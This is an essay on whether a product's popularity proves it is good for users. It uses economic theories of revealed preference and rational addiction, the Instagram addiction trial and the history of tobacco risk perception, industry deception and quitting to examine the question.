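# Does popularity show that a product is good for its users? Revealed preference, addiction and the tobacco precedent

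## When does choosing a product show that it is good for the chooser?

People often defend a widely used product by arguing that nobody forces customers to buy cigarettes, open Instagram or talk to a chatbot, so if many people keep doing it, the product must be good for them. Economists have a more careful version of this argument, called revealed preference, in which they infer how a person ranks the available options from what that person chooses. Much of welfare economics relies on it, where welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. Cigarettes are the obvious difficulty, because they were among the most popular consumer goods in the world for much of the twentieth century and killed a great many of the people who bought them.

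Technology executives now make the popularity argument about their own products. On 18 February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Instagram's owner, Meta, testified in Los Angeles in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal milestones in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. He said his basic assumption was that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg conceded that this can be true, but did not think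 it applied to Instagram.

Zuckerberg assumed that people use a product more if it is valuable. The popularity argument needs the reverse, that a product is valuable if people use it more, which follows only if little besides value increases use. Lanier had named one other cause, and habit, advertising, a lack of substitutes and the presence of friends could also increase use. Zuckerberg responded to such doubts in court, according to CCStartup's *Zuckerberg testifies in front of jury during social media addiction trial* (2026), by saying that a bad product may hold people for a while, but those who are unhappy with it will eventually stop using it.

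Business analysts reason the same way from longer records of use. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, recalled in 2022 that Facebook's users hated the News Feed when it first appeared. Some protested outside the company's offices, and many more protested online, mostly on Facebook itself. Facebook added some controls and kept the feed. In Thompson's account, users said they didn't want the News Feed (their stated preference), but their behaviour showed that they did (their revealed preference), and the next fifteen years proved the company right. Chris Krycho, in *Revealed and Stated Preferences*, had already objected to an earlier Thompson article that made a similar argument. He accepted that behaviour better predicts what users will do, but objected that people then treat it as the standard for what users ought to get, which no parent would do with a child's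 choices.

### What economists infer from a choice

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference in 1938. He wanted to define preference by choice alone, so that economists could study consumers without making claims about their minds. Most economists did not accept that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they did adopt his test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference. For example, a shopper is choosing between basket A, with two bags of coffee and one of tea, and basket B, with one bag of coffee and three of tea. At $5 a bag, A costs $15 and B costs $20. She buys B, which reveals that she prefers it to A. The next month coffee costs $10 and tea $4, so A costs $24 and B costs $22. If she now buys A, she breaks the axiom, because she could have had B for less.

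A shopper whose purchases are consistent with one another behaves as if she were following a fixed ranking. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* notes that this ranking is "not necessarily the true preference of the chooser". It may also have nothing to do with what is good for her. For example, someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day at any price he can afford is choosing consistently.

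Economists have to add premises to get from consistent behaviour to conclusions about welfare. Douglas Bernheim, writing in 2016, lists the standard ones: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgements, and we seek to benefit ourselves when we choose. These premises are attractive because they replace a hard question with an easier one. To judge whether someone would be better off if a policy led them to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, an economist who accepts the premises only has to find out which one they would choose.

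The same premises allow economists to measure the benefit in money. The usual measure is consumer surplus, the most a buyer would pay for a product minus its price. A buyer who would pay $12 for a pack of cigarettes priced at $8 gains $4, and if two others would pay $10 and $9, the three together gain $7. This measure is misleading when people's choices are a poor guide to what benefits them. If dependence raises the first buyer's limit from $12 to $20, his measured surplus triples to $12, just as it would if he were willing to pay $20 because the cigarettes had improved.

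### Three inferences in one

The popularity argument has three steps: people chose a product, so they preferred it; they preferred it, so it made them better off; and it made each user better off, so it benefited everyone affected.

People's choices can differ from their preferences even when the stakes are high and no drug is involved. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after starting work. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. The change is unlikely to have altered so many employees' views about saving, and most of the difference comes from people keeping the default. Digital products have defaults too. YouTube's autoplay starts the next video without any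 action from the viewer, and the minutes still count as viewing.

The best-known objection to inferring welfare from preference comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complained that economists assign a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what she should do and describe what she actually does. Someone with no use for distinctions between such different things, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera). People regularly choose against their own advantage for good reasons, as when they give money away or keep an awkward promise. In a smaller example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, though she would enjoy it and would have taken an apple if there had also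 been an orange.

Sen's point creates a problem for the argument from popularity, which looks easy because "preferred" changes meaning partway through. If the word just means "chose", then users prefer Instagram by definition, and saying so tells us nothing about their welfare. If it means "judged better for themselves", the claim is relevant to their welfare, but counting users is not enough to establish it.

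Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that preferences can be evidence of welfare, even though welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. They consider this evidence reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that somebody still has to show that preferences are reliable enough to serve as evidence of welfare. That seems right, and their reliability will differ from product to product.

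Even when we can correctly infer that a product is good for each user, it may affect other people. Consumer surplus measures only the benefit to buyers, so it leaves out the harm to colleagues who breathe a smoker's smoke and to the neighbours of someone who is very happy with his loud motorcycle.

### When the inference holds

Choosing a product is good evidence that it benefits the chooser when the chooser is informed, acts on settled wishes, has tastes the product did not create, has real alternatives, and is not made worse off merely because others use it.

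People can choose the worse option for themselves because they are misinformed. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she misremembers it as holding bananas. It holds pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Beshears and colleagues describe a similar problem with retirement savings. In surveys, workers on average rate their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, and many hold their retirement savings in it. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and wiped out their employees' holdings, workers at other firms did little to reduce their own holdings of employer stock. People learn best from quick, personal feedback, as when a late fee teaches them to pay a credit card bill on time. Zuckerberg's claim that unhappy users leave over time is therefore most plausible for harms that users feel quickly,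 and much less plausible for harms that arrive decades later or that users attribute to something else.

A well-informed person may still choose against her own plans. Economists model this with present bias, which is extra weight on the present over every later time. Beshears and colleagues work through an investment that lowers well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 a period later, for someone who counts everything in the future at half its value. Suppose the investment is an hour at the gym on Friday. On Monday, she halves both numbers, compares a loss of 2 with a gain of 3, and plans to go. On Friday, the loss is immediate and counts in full, while the gain still counts for half, so she compares 4 with 3 and stays at home. Her behaviour alone cannot show which of these two opposite preferences reflects her welfare. Usage data from an app that is one tap away record only choices like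 Friday's, made when the immediate effects count in full.

Some products create the desire they satisfy. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for years wakes with a headache that the first cup removes. He is right to prefer the cup to the headache, but that preference does not show that he is better off than if he had never started. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) raises the same worry about AI systems that recommend and persuade while responding to what users want, since they can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to induce. People also acquire tastes for opera and chess through exposure, and few would call that a trick. A taste that came from using a product is therefore not necessarily bad, but it is not independent evidence that the product is good.

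A choice shows only that the chooser preferred an option to the available alternatives. If a school posts its notices only on a messaging app, a parent who installs the app shows that she prefers having it to missing the notices, but not that she prefers it to email.

The remaining condition is that people don't use the product only because others do. For example, when an entrance exam has a fixed number of places, each child gains from having a private tutor if the other children have one, so it makes sense for each family to pay. But if every family pays, the children may be ranked much as before, and all the families are poorer. Economists call a product a "product market trap" when many people use it only because others do and would prefer that it didn't exist. They have looked for such a trap in social media.

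### Why defer to choice at all?

Most economists still treat choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser, although it can mislead in many ways, and they have better reasons than habit for doing so. Bernheim gives two. People's views about their own lives carry special weight because the lives are theirs, and their experience is private, so others can only make educated guesses about how things feel to them. He also argues that behavioural research has found fewer errors than people suppose. It has shown that people misjudge which means will lead to the outcomes they care about, as Norma did with her boxes, but not that they care about the wrong outcomes. An analyst who thinks Norma ought to like pears more disagrees with her but has no evidence that she is mistaken.

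Johanna Thoma (2020) describes relying on observed choices as a form of humility about other people's interests. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Behavioral economics and paternalism*, traces the two traditional objections to paternalism, from welfare and from autonomy, back to Mill, and adds that government paternalism raises special concerns. In a famous case of such interference, the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and gave up in 1933. Commentators can also misjudge what people like. When one writer asserted that nobody loves Facebook, Mother Jones (2014) called the idea elitist and compared it to saying that nobody loves Walmart, which is true among people with relatively high incomes but false of tens of millions of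 others.

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem either. According to Fortune's *Facebook and the Art of the Click* (2017), many people who answer Facebook's surveys claim to prefer news to lighter posts, yet nearly everything they click on is a baby photo or a funny video. They may click out of weakness, or they may claim to prefer news out of vanity when they really enjoy the baby photos more.

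Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, asks regulators to presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives, provided those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. He would have regulators drop that presumption when there is good evidence that the choices make people's lives worse. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further, holding that coercion is acceptable, and perhaps obligatory, whenever its benefits exceed its costs, as Sunstein summarises her view in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*. They disagree much more about what governments may do than about whether people's choices can be bad for them.

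### Addictive does not mean worthless

Evidence that a product is addictive does not show that its users get nothing from it, though critics of popular products sometimes draw that conclusion. If dependence makes choice a poor guide to benefit, we cannot infer from users' choices how large the benefit is, or that it is zero. Beshears and colleagues treat behaviour as the joint result of people's real interests and of errors, impulses and inattention, so even a flawed choice carries some information about those interests.

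Suppose a smoker would pay $20 for a pack in the middle of a craving and $5 on a calm morning, and the shop charges $8. She gains $12 from buying it if we use the craving figure and loses $3 if we use the calm one. When choices conflict, Bernheim's rule is to keep only the conclusions they agree on. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, Bernheim concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. By the same rule, the pack is worth between $5 and $20 to the smoker, provided that both figures already allow for the harm to her health. This range rules out the claim that she gets nothing from the pack, but it doesn't show whether she should buy it at $8. An analyst who wants a firmer answer needs grounds for discarding one of the two figures, and economists' models of addiction differ on what those grounds are.

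Users of the same product also differ. Lanier told jurors that his client had spent 16 hours on Instagram on her heaviest recorded day, against a milestone of 40 minutes per user in 2023. Proof that Instagram harmed her would not show that it harms someone who looks at it over breakfast, and even a million satisfied users of that kind would be no evidence about her.

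## Did smokers know the risks, and could they stop?

In 1965, when the US government began regular surveys of smoking, 42% of American adults smoked, including just over half of men. For their choices to show that cigarettes were good for them, smokers had to be informed and acting on settled wishes. Researchers have argued for decades about whether they met either condition. The evidence on what smokers knew is more favorable to the popularity argument than the evidence on whether they could stop.

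### What smokers believed

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published the first large studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. Early in 1954, about four in ten Americans told pollsters that smoking was a cause of the disease. Ten years later the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report confirming the link. The historian Allan Brandt writes that it contained few surprises, because the committee that wrote it had only reviewed existing research and polls showed that most Americans already associated cigarettes with cancer. From 1966, Congress required a warning on every pack. People who started smoking in 1970 were therefore warned of a risk that those who started in 1945 had little way of knowing about.

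Most people, then, came to know that smoking was dangerous. In *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?*, the economist Kip Viscusi (1990) examined how dangerous they thought it was, using a national telephone survey that asked 3,119 people aged 16 or over how many of 100 cigarette smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average guess was 43. Smokers guessed 37 on average, but Viscusi put the true figure between 5 and 10. People who gave higher figures were less likely to smoke, as we would expect if they were weighing the risk. Viscusi (1991) found that younger people overestimated the danger more than older people did. If he is right, ignorance of the risk did not make cigarettes popular, and accurate information would have made them more popular.

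Cigarette companies later paid Viscusi to make a similar case in a comment on warning labels proposed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though he said the industry had funded none of his research. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016) report the payment in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, but they read the evidence much as he does. They think consumers mostly know the health risks but may underestimate how hard it is to quit.

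In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1998) argued that Viscusi's numbers, which he did not dispute, don't measure what people need to know. A probability leaves out how bad the outcome is. When Lennart Sjöberg asked people to rate the risk of 43 misfortunes, they rated catching a cold as far riskier than AIDS, because they were judging only how likely each one was. A teenager who says that 40 smokers in 100 get lung cancer may have no idea what the disease is like.

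Research on older smokers supports Slovic on this point. The economists Frank Sloan and Kerry Smith, with Donald Taylor, gave anti-smoking messages to about 250 smokers in North Carolina. Some read refined figures on their chance of dying, and others read about disability and quality of life in messages tailored to their age and habits. According to Duke University's *New Book Examines What It Takes to Get Older Adults to Quit* (2003), only the second kind of message made people likely to smoke less. In a large national survey of people in their fifties and sixties, the researchers also found that smokers tended to quit after a heart attack or the onset of severe emphysema, but not after they started having trouble climbing stairs.

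Slovic also objected that Viscusi had asked people about the risk to 100 other smokers rather than to themselves. Smokers may believe that cigarettes are dangerous but still expect to be fine themselves. In 2003, the US government's Health Information National Trends Survey asked some smokers about the average smoker and others about themselves. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), they rated the average smoker's chance of lung cancer at 3.77 and their own at 3.17. More than half thought their own risk was at most twice a non-smoker's, although even light smokers had about nine times the risk. Heavy smokers rated their danger barely higher than light smokers did, and more than half of all smokers agreed that exercise can undo most of the effects of smoking.

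According to Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993), Viscusi had already rejected the idea that smokers exempt themselves from the danger, because his statistical analysis showed that people's beliefs about the risks to smokers in general affect their own behaviour. Both claims can be true, since a belief that smoking is very dangerous may put many people off while those who smoke anyway underestimate their own risk.

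Slovic also objected that people smoke one cigarette at a time. He surveyed 321 high school students in a small coastal town in Oregon, and nearly all of them, including the smokers, agreed that smoking a pack a day eventually harms a person's health. But of the 50 who smoked six or more cigarettes a day, about a third thought smoking carried no risk at all for the first few years, and about 40% thought the next cigarette would probably do no harm.

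None of these beliefs is very foolish on its own. The next cigarette probably won't do any harm that a doctor could detect. But a pack a day for forty years comes to about 300,000 cigarettes, and a smoker could think the same about each one. A teenager who sees little risk in smoking until he is 25 is roughly right, provided he does stop then. Richard Doll and his colleagues, who followed male British doctors for fifty years, found that those who stopped at about 30 avoided almost all of the extra risk of early death.

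Viscusi's respondents also overestimated the share of smokers who die from smoking, by the estimates available to him. But in 2004 Doll and his colleagues reported, from the same British research, that cigarettes kill about half of those who keep smoking them. Guesses of around half, which counted as exaggerations when Viscusi collected them, now look about right.

People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, asked current and former smokers how many of 1,000 people who never smoked would get lung cancer, and how many of 1,000 who smoked a pack a day for twenty years from the age of 20. The true figures are about 4 and 30, but the average answers were about 216 and 480. Respondents overestimated the danger to smokers, as Viscusi had found, but they overestimated the danger to non-smokers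 by a larger factor. Someone who answers 200 and 500 thinks that smoking multiplies the risk by 2.5, when the true figure is about 7. Three-quarters of respondents underestimated this ratio.

Which error matters depends on whether people weigh the difference between the two risks or their ratio. Someone who answers 200 for nonsmokers and 500 for smokers believes that smoking adds 300 cases per 1,000 people, when the true figure is 26. Anyone who weighed that difference would be too frightened of cigarettes. Krosnick and colleagues found that people don't seem to use the difference. Smokers who gave high ratios were more likely to have quit, by about 14 percentage points between the lower and upper quarters of the sample, while the difference predicted almost nothing. This is good evidence about how people think, but weaker evidence that a wrong ratio keeps them smoking, since people who have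 quit may raise their estimates afterwards to justify the effort.

The strongest evidence for Viscusi's view comes from a group that includes Frank Sloan, who had worked on the North Carolina messages. In *Are mature smokers misinformed?* (2009), Khwaja, Silverman and colleagues asked people aged 50 to 70 about their chances of survival and of various diseases and disabilities, and compared each answer with a probability calculated for that person from a large national health survey. Smokers were not too optimistic, and if anything were slightly pessimistic. The researchers found no evidence that misinformation about health keeps people of that age from quitting. However, these smokers had lived through decades of warnings, so their beliefs in the study are weak evidence of what they believed when they started smoking.

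### What the companies knew and said

While the public was learning about the risks, cigarette companies were trying to slow that learning. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. The following month they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," and promised that the industry would pay for research.

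In a private 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A 1969 memo from the same company about how to deal with the scientific evidence contained the words "Doubt is our product". Yet in April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

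In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued the manufacturers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written for organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public. She found that they had deceived people about the health effects of smoking and second-hand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine, the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes and their marketing to young people. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009.

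According to the FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), a proposed rule that relies on the judgment, the court found that companies had studied how nicotine acts on the body and designed cigarettes to control the dose precisely. They had learned early on that with too little nicotine, new smokers would not become addicted and established smokers would be able to quit. From the 1960s they had programmes to produce any level of nicotine they wanted, and they looked for the dose that would keep customers smoking. A manufacturer who adjusts a soup until more people buy it is probably improving the soup, but if the adjustment works by making it harder to stop, higher sales do not show that customers like the product more.

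Light cigarettes show how a choice based on a false belief about safety can look like a preference. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke, so the machines used for official tests recorded less tar. Smokers who needed a certain amount of nicotine could still get it by puffing harder or covering the holes with their fingers. Many smokers who were worried about their health switched to these brands, and some of them might otherwise have quit. Cummings, Hyland and colleagues (2004), in *Are smokers adequately informed about the health risks of smoking*, surveyed 1,046 American smokers and found that they knew much less about filters and low-tar cigarettes than about the diseases that smoking causes.

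It is harder to say how much the deception changed behaviour. Khwaja and colleagues accept that misleading statements may have encouraged some people to start smoking, but doubt that the statements stopped older smokers from quitting. In public, the industry's spokesmen called the science unsettled, while in court its lawyers argued against sick customers that everybody knew the risks. Slovic pointed out that Viscusi's surveys seemed to support that defence. But the surveys cover the 1980s, when the public knew far more than it had in 1954.

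Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections. After eleven years of litigation over the wording, the corrections ran as advertisements on television and in newspapers for a year, starting in November 2017. An opinion piece in the public-health journal BCPHR called them dull, badly placed and designed to fail.

### Starting young

Most smokers decided to start as children. The Surgeon General reported in 2012 that 88% of adults who had ever smoked daily first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, and 99% by 26. These figures slightly overstate how early people become smokers, since many try one cigarette years before they smoke regularly. When Gallup asked smokers when they had started, 36% said before 16 and another 35% said between 16 and 18. A 1984 R.J. Reynolds strategy paper also noted that fewer than a third of smokers start after 18 and only 5% after 24, and called younger adult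 smokers "the only source of replacement smokers".

Few defenders of free choice apply their principle to fifteen-year-olds. Mill limited his to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and courts will not usually hold a minor to a contract. If most smokers started too young to give valid consent, their starting is weak evidence of what was good for them. Their continuing to smoke might be better evidence. A 45-year-old who started at 16 has had 27 adult years in which to change his mind, and a defender of the popularity argument can fairly say that he has chosen each day to smoke. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how far smoking between 16 and 18 had weakened his ability to stop.

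Many teenage smokers expected to stop. In a long-running national study, University of Michigan researchers asked high school seniors whether they would be smoking in five years. Among those who smoked at least a pack a day, 32% said that they probably or definitely would not. Slovic reports that five to six years later, 13% of the pack-a-day smokers had quit and 72% still smoked a pack or more. Of those who had smoked only one to five cigarettes a day, 32% had quit and 48% were smoking more.

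The Oregon teenagers who saw no danger in the first few years of smoking could safely act on that belief only if they quit in time, and the evidence on pack-a-day seniors suggests that most did not. They misjudged whether they would still be smoking in five years. This mistake matters most for the argument about knowledge, because learning the lung cancer rates would not have corrected it.

Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, go further and doubt that beginners make a calculation at all. Viscusi had portrayed beginners as weighing risks against benefits. Slovic and colleagues describe them as giving the risks little or no conscious thought, enjoying something new and exciting with their friends, and starting to think about health only after they have become regular smokers. On this account, beginners have heard of addiction but do not understand it until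 they are addicted. The National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) discusses this account in its review of how adolescents see the risks of smoking, and notes that many studies never asked whether the smokers had yet experienced any good or bad results themselves.

### What nicotine does

Inhaled nicotine passes from the lungs into the blood and reaches the brain within about twenty seconds. There it attaches to receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's own chemical messengers, and triggers the release of dopamine, which strengthens whatever behaviour came just before. At ten puffs a cigarette, a pack-a-day smoker repeats this process 200 times a day, or about 73,000 times a year. With repeated exposure the brain grows more of these receptors and many of them stop responding, so the smoker needs nicotine to feel normal.

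The body clears half of the nicotine in about two hours. By morning a regular smoker has little left and may be irritable, anxious, hungry and unable to concentrate until the first cigarette. The pleasure of that cigarette is partly relief from a state that earlier cigarettes produced, as with a coffee drinker's first cup. After quitting, these symptoms are usually worst in the first week and fade over a few weeks, though cravings can return for much longer.

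The Surgeon General's committee had decided in 1964 that smoking was a habit rather than an addiction. In 1988 his successor C. Everett Koop reversed this in a report devoted to nicotine. It set out three main criteria for a drug that causes dependence:

- The drug largely controls the user's behaviour, so that he takes it compulsively, often in spite of a wish to stop.
- The drug acts on the brain to alter mood or thinking.
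- The drug itself rewards the behaviour of taking it, so that people or laboratory animals will work for another dose.

The report listed further signs that often accompany dependence, including use despite harm, relapse after quitting, craving, tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal symptoms. Koop concluded that cigarettes are addictive, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes behind the addiction resemble those behind addiction to heroin and cocaine.

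These criteria describe a strong pull that people resist with varying success, so a user can meet them and still be able to stop. They also leave room for causes other than nicotine. Philip Morris publicly accepted in 2000 that smoking is addictive, and its scientists later described dependence as a mixture of biological, social, psychological and environmental causes, with nicotine as one component. The company had obvious reasons to favor that account, but independent researchers also give weight to smokers' surroundings and routines. The account gives little support for inferring benefit from sales, because a smoker who lights up whenever he sits in a particular bar is responding to a cue he may wish he could ignore.

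### Wanting to quit and quitting

In 2022, about 68% of American adults who smoked wanted to quit, 53% had tried in the past year and 9% had succeeded, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. So roughly one in six of those who tried succeeded. HealthDay's *Smokin' Mad* (2002) reports that 893 British smokers surveyed that year expected to do much better, overestimating their chance of quitting and underestimating how long it would take. Middle-aged smokers therefore seem to share the optimism of American high school seniors.

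Yet about three in five Americans who ever smoked have quit, most of them without medication or counselling. A low chance of success in any one year is compatible with a good chance over a lifetime. If 9% of the remaining smokers quit every year and stayed off cigarettes, about 60% would have stopped within ten years. In practice progress is slower, because some relapse and those who keep smoking tend to be more dependent. But "addicted smokers can't quit" is false as a general statement. The harm comes mainly from quitting late. Doll and his colleagues found that doctors who stopped at 60 gained about three years of life expectancy, and those who stopped at 30 gained about ten.

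Some people also smoke lightly for years without difficulty. The psychologist Saul Shiffman studied smokers he called "chippers", who had long smoked five or fewer cigarettes a day and showed hardly any withdrawal when they went without. For them, cigarettes look much more like an ordinary purchase. They seem to be a minority even among young light smokers. Of high school seniors who smoked one to five cigarettes a day, about four-fifths had either quit or were smoking more by the follow-up. Control over smoking also does not make it safe. Hackshaw and colleagues (2018) combined 141 studies and found that smoking one cigarette a day carries around half the extra risk of heart disease of smoking twenty.

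Smokers' regret is the most striking evidence against the idea that their choices reflect what they want, but it is also the easiest to overstate. In a 2002 survey of more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, about 90% agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started. Slovic and colleagues report that more than 85% of adult American smokers and about 80% of smokers aged 14 to 22 said the same. When Slovic questioned 58 daily smokers at the University of Oregon in 1998, only 55% did, though the figure was 65% among those who had smoked for five years or more.

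An economist may call these answers cheap talk, since smokers lose nothing by telling an interviewer that they wish they had never started. Smokers know what doctors and relatives want to hear and may answer accordingly, as Facebook's users perhaps do when asked about news. They are also answering after they have had the pleasure and while the harm is still to come. Regulation's *New Cigarette Paternalism* (2002) gives a reason to distrust how policymakers interpret such surveys, which is that most of them don't smoke and so tend to see any decision to smoke as a mistake. Regret about starting is also different from a wish to stop now. Someone may wish he had never begun and still prefer, at 55, to keep smoking rather than go through withdrawal, and some economists have built formal models in which fully rational people do this.

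Attempts to quit are harder to dismiss than expressions of regret, because they take effort. Someone who endures two weeks of irritability and poor sleep to stop smoking is revealing a preference in the economist's sense, and about half of American smokers try to quit each year. Their regret also follows the pattern we would expect if it were sincere. Slovic and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they would not start again if they felt more addicted, had tried to quit more often, smoked more and had smoked for longer. But nearly half of smokers make no attempt in a given year, including some who say they want to stop. The share who try is a better guide to what smokers want than the share who express regret, and it still weakens the argument from popularity for at least half of the product's users.

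Gallup found that 72% of smokers considered themselves addicted, yet 77% believed that they could quit if they decided to. Only 13% said that they would take up smoking if they had to do it over again. Some of the 77% were surely right, but others seem to have been overconfident, like the seniors who expected to have quit within five years.

The 2015 Tobacco Products and Risk Perceptions Survey, a national survey of American adults, sorted 1,284 smokers by whether they regretted starting, felt addicted and intended to quit. About 60% fell into the most discontented group. Fewer than 4% were at the other end, with no regrets, little or no sense of being addicted and no plan to quit soon, if at all. Their purchases come closest to showing that cigarettes are worth having for the people who buy them. The United States has about 28 million adult smokers, so this group would number roughly a million.

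## Can an addict's choices be rational?

The roughly one million contented American smokers fit the popularity argument easily. Economists disagree about the others, many of whom keep buying cigarettes but wish they had never started. Since the 1980s, economists have written several formal models of addiction, in which a person weighs the pleasure of a drug against its price and the harm it does her. The models differ on what mistakes, if any, she makes. Those mistakes determine whether her purchases are evidence that cigarettes are good for her, and whether a tax can help the people who pay it.

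### Addiction as a plan

Becker and Murphy (1988) present the best-known model in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict has stable tastes, foresees the consequences of using the drug and follows a consistent plan. In the model, a smoker's utility, or how well off she is by her own standards, depends on how much she smokes now, what else she consumes, and a stock that measures her past smoking. She chooses the plan that gives her the most utility over her life, with later years counting for less than earlier ones.

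Smoking adds to the stock, and part of the stock fades over time:

change in stock = c − d × S

Here c is current smoking, S is the stock and d is the share of the stock that fades each year. If a woman smokes 100 packs a year and a fifth of her stock fades each year, the stock is 100 after one year, 180 after two and 244 after three. It levels off at 500, where the amount that fades each year equals the amount she smokes.

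A large stock of past smoking makes her feel worse, but it also makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. Suppose a cigarette lifts a beginner's mood from 0 to 2. After years of smoking, her mood is −6 without a cigarette and −1 with one. Even when she smokes, she feels worse than a beginner who smokes (tolerance), but each cigarette raises her mood by 5 rather than 2 (habit formation). Her purchases reveal the gain of 5, but not that her mood would have been 0 if she had never started.

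The rational addict sees this coming, because she pays attention to what Becker and Murphy call the full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm that a cigarette will do her later. If a pack costs $8 and she values its future harm to her health, earnings and mood at $10, its full price is $18, and she buys it only if it is worth at least that much to her now. As her stock grows, the next pack becomes more valuable to her, but its full price rises too. Past smoking increases present smoking only when

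(σ + 2d) × A > B

where σ is the yearly rate at which she discounts the future, A is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the value of the next cigarette, and B is how much it adds to the harm done by each further unit of stock. Impatient people have a high σ and are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

If habit formation is strong enough, there is a threshold for the stock of past consumption, below which smoking dwindles to nothing and above which it grows into a heavy habit. This would explain why few people smoke lightly for long, and how a temporary shock can have permanent effects. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may come home with a stock above the threshold and keep using it, although most American veterans who were addicted in Vietnam stopped. The threshold would also explain why people end strong addictions abruptly. Each cigarette makes later ones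 more worthwhile, so someone who has decided to stop gains little by tapering off.

The model also predicts that people respond more to a price rise in the long run, as their stocks of past consumption adjust, than in the first year. Becker and Murphy report that, in estimates based on their model, a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 6% in the long run, while most other studies found a fall of 4% to 5%. The model also predicts that people smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year, because a habit is worth less to someone who will have to pay more to keep it up.

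In this model, the fact that people smoke is good evidence that smoking was worth it to them. Some critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something else, such as a divorce or a death, has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier without the drug. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. In their view, both groups will act when they find a way to make the long-term gain exceed the short-term loss.

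A tax can then only hurt an informed smoker, unless it protects her from other people's smoke. Suppose the government adds $2 to a pack whose full price was $18. A woman who values the pack at $19 stops buying it and loses $1 of net benefit. Another, who values it at $25, keeps buying and pays $2 more. The government could refund her $2, but nobody receives the $1 that the first woman lost.

In Becker and Murphy's model, "rational" means less than it seems to. They let people discount the future at any rate, and they ask whether someone who almost entirely ignores the future should be called rational. A 17-year-old who gives no weight to his life at 50 can meet every condition of the model while smoking himself to death. His choices are consistent, but we can conclude that they are good for him only if we accept his indifference to his later life.

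### Learning too late

Becker and Murphy's addict knows from the start how the drug will affect her, so she has little reason for regret. Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, also assume a consistent planner, but she is unsure whether she is prone to addiction and revises her belief as she smokes.

Suppose smoking brings a gain of 10 to people who are not prone to addiction and a loss of 50 to people who are. Someone who thinks she has a 10% chance of being prone expects a gain of 9 and a loss of 5, so she tries it. If she is prone, she finds out by smoking, and by then she may have smoked enough that continuing is better for her than stopping. She regrets starting, although she reasoned correctly from what she believed. If her true chance was 40%, her expected result was a net loss of 14. According to Orphanides and Zervos, the people most likely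 to develop a harmful addiction are prone people who believe it could not happen to them.

This fits the high school seniors who wrongly expected to quit within five years. It also weakens the popularity argument, because an addicted smoker's purchases show that she currently prefers smoking to quitting, and her first purchases show only that she thought the risk of addiction was worth taking. A tax would protect people who underestimate their risk, but it would also deter some who could have smoked happily. Accurate information about who is prone to addiction would be better, if it were available.

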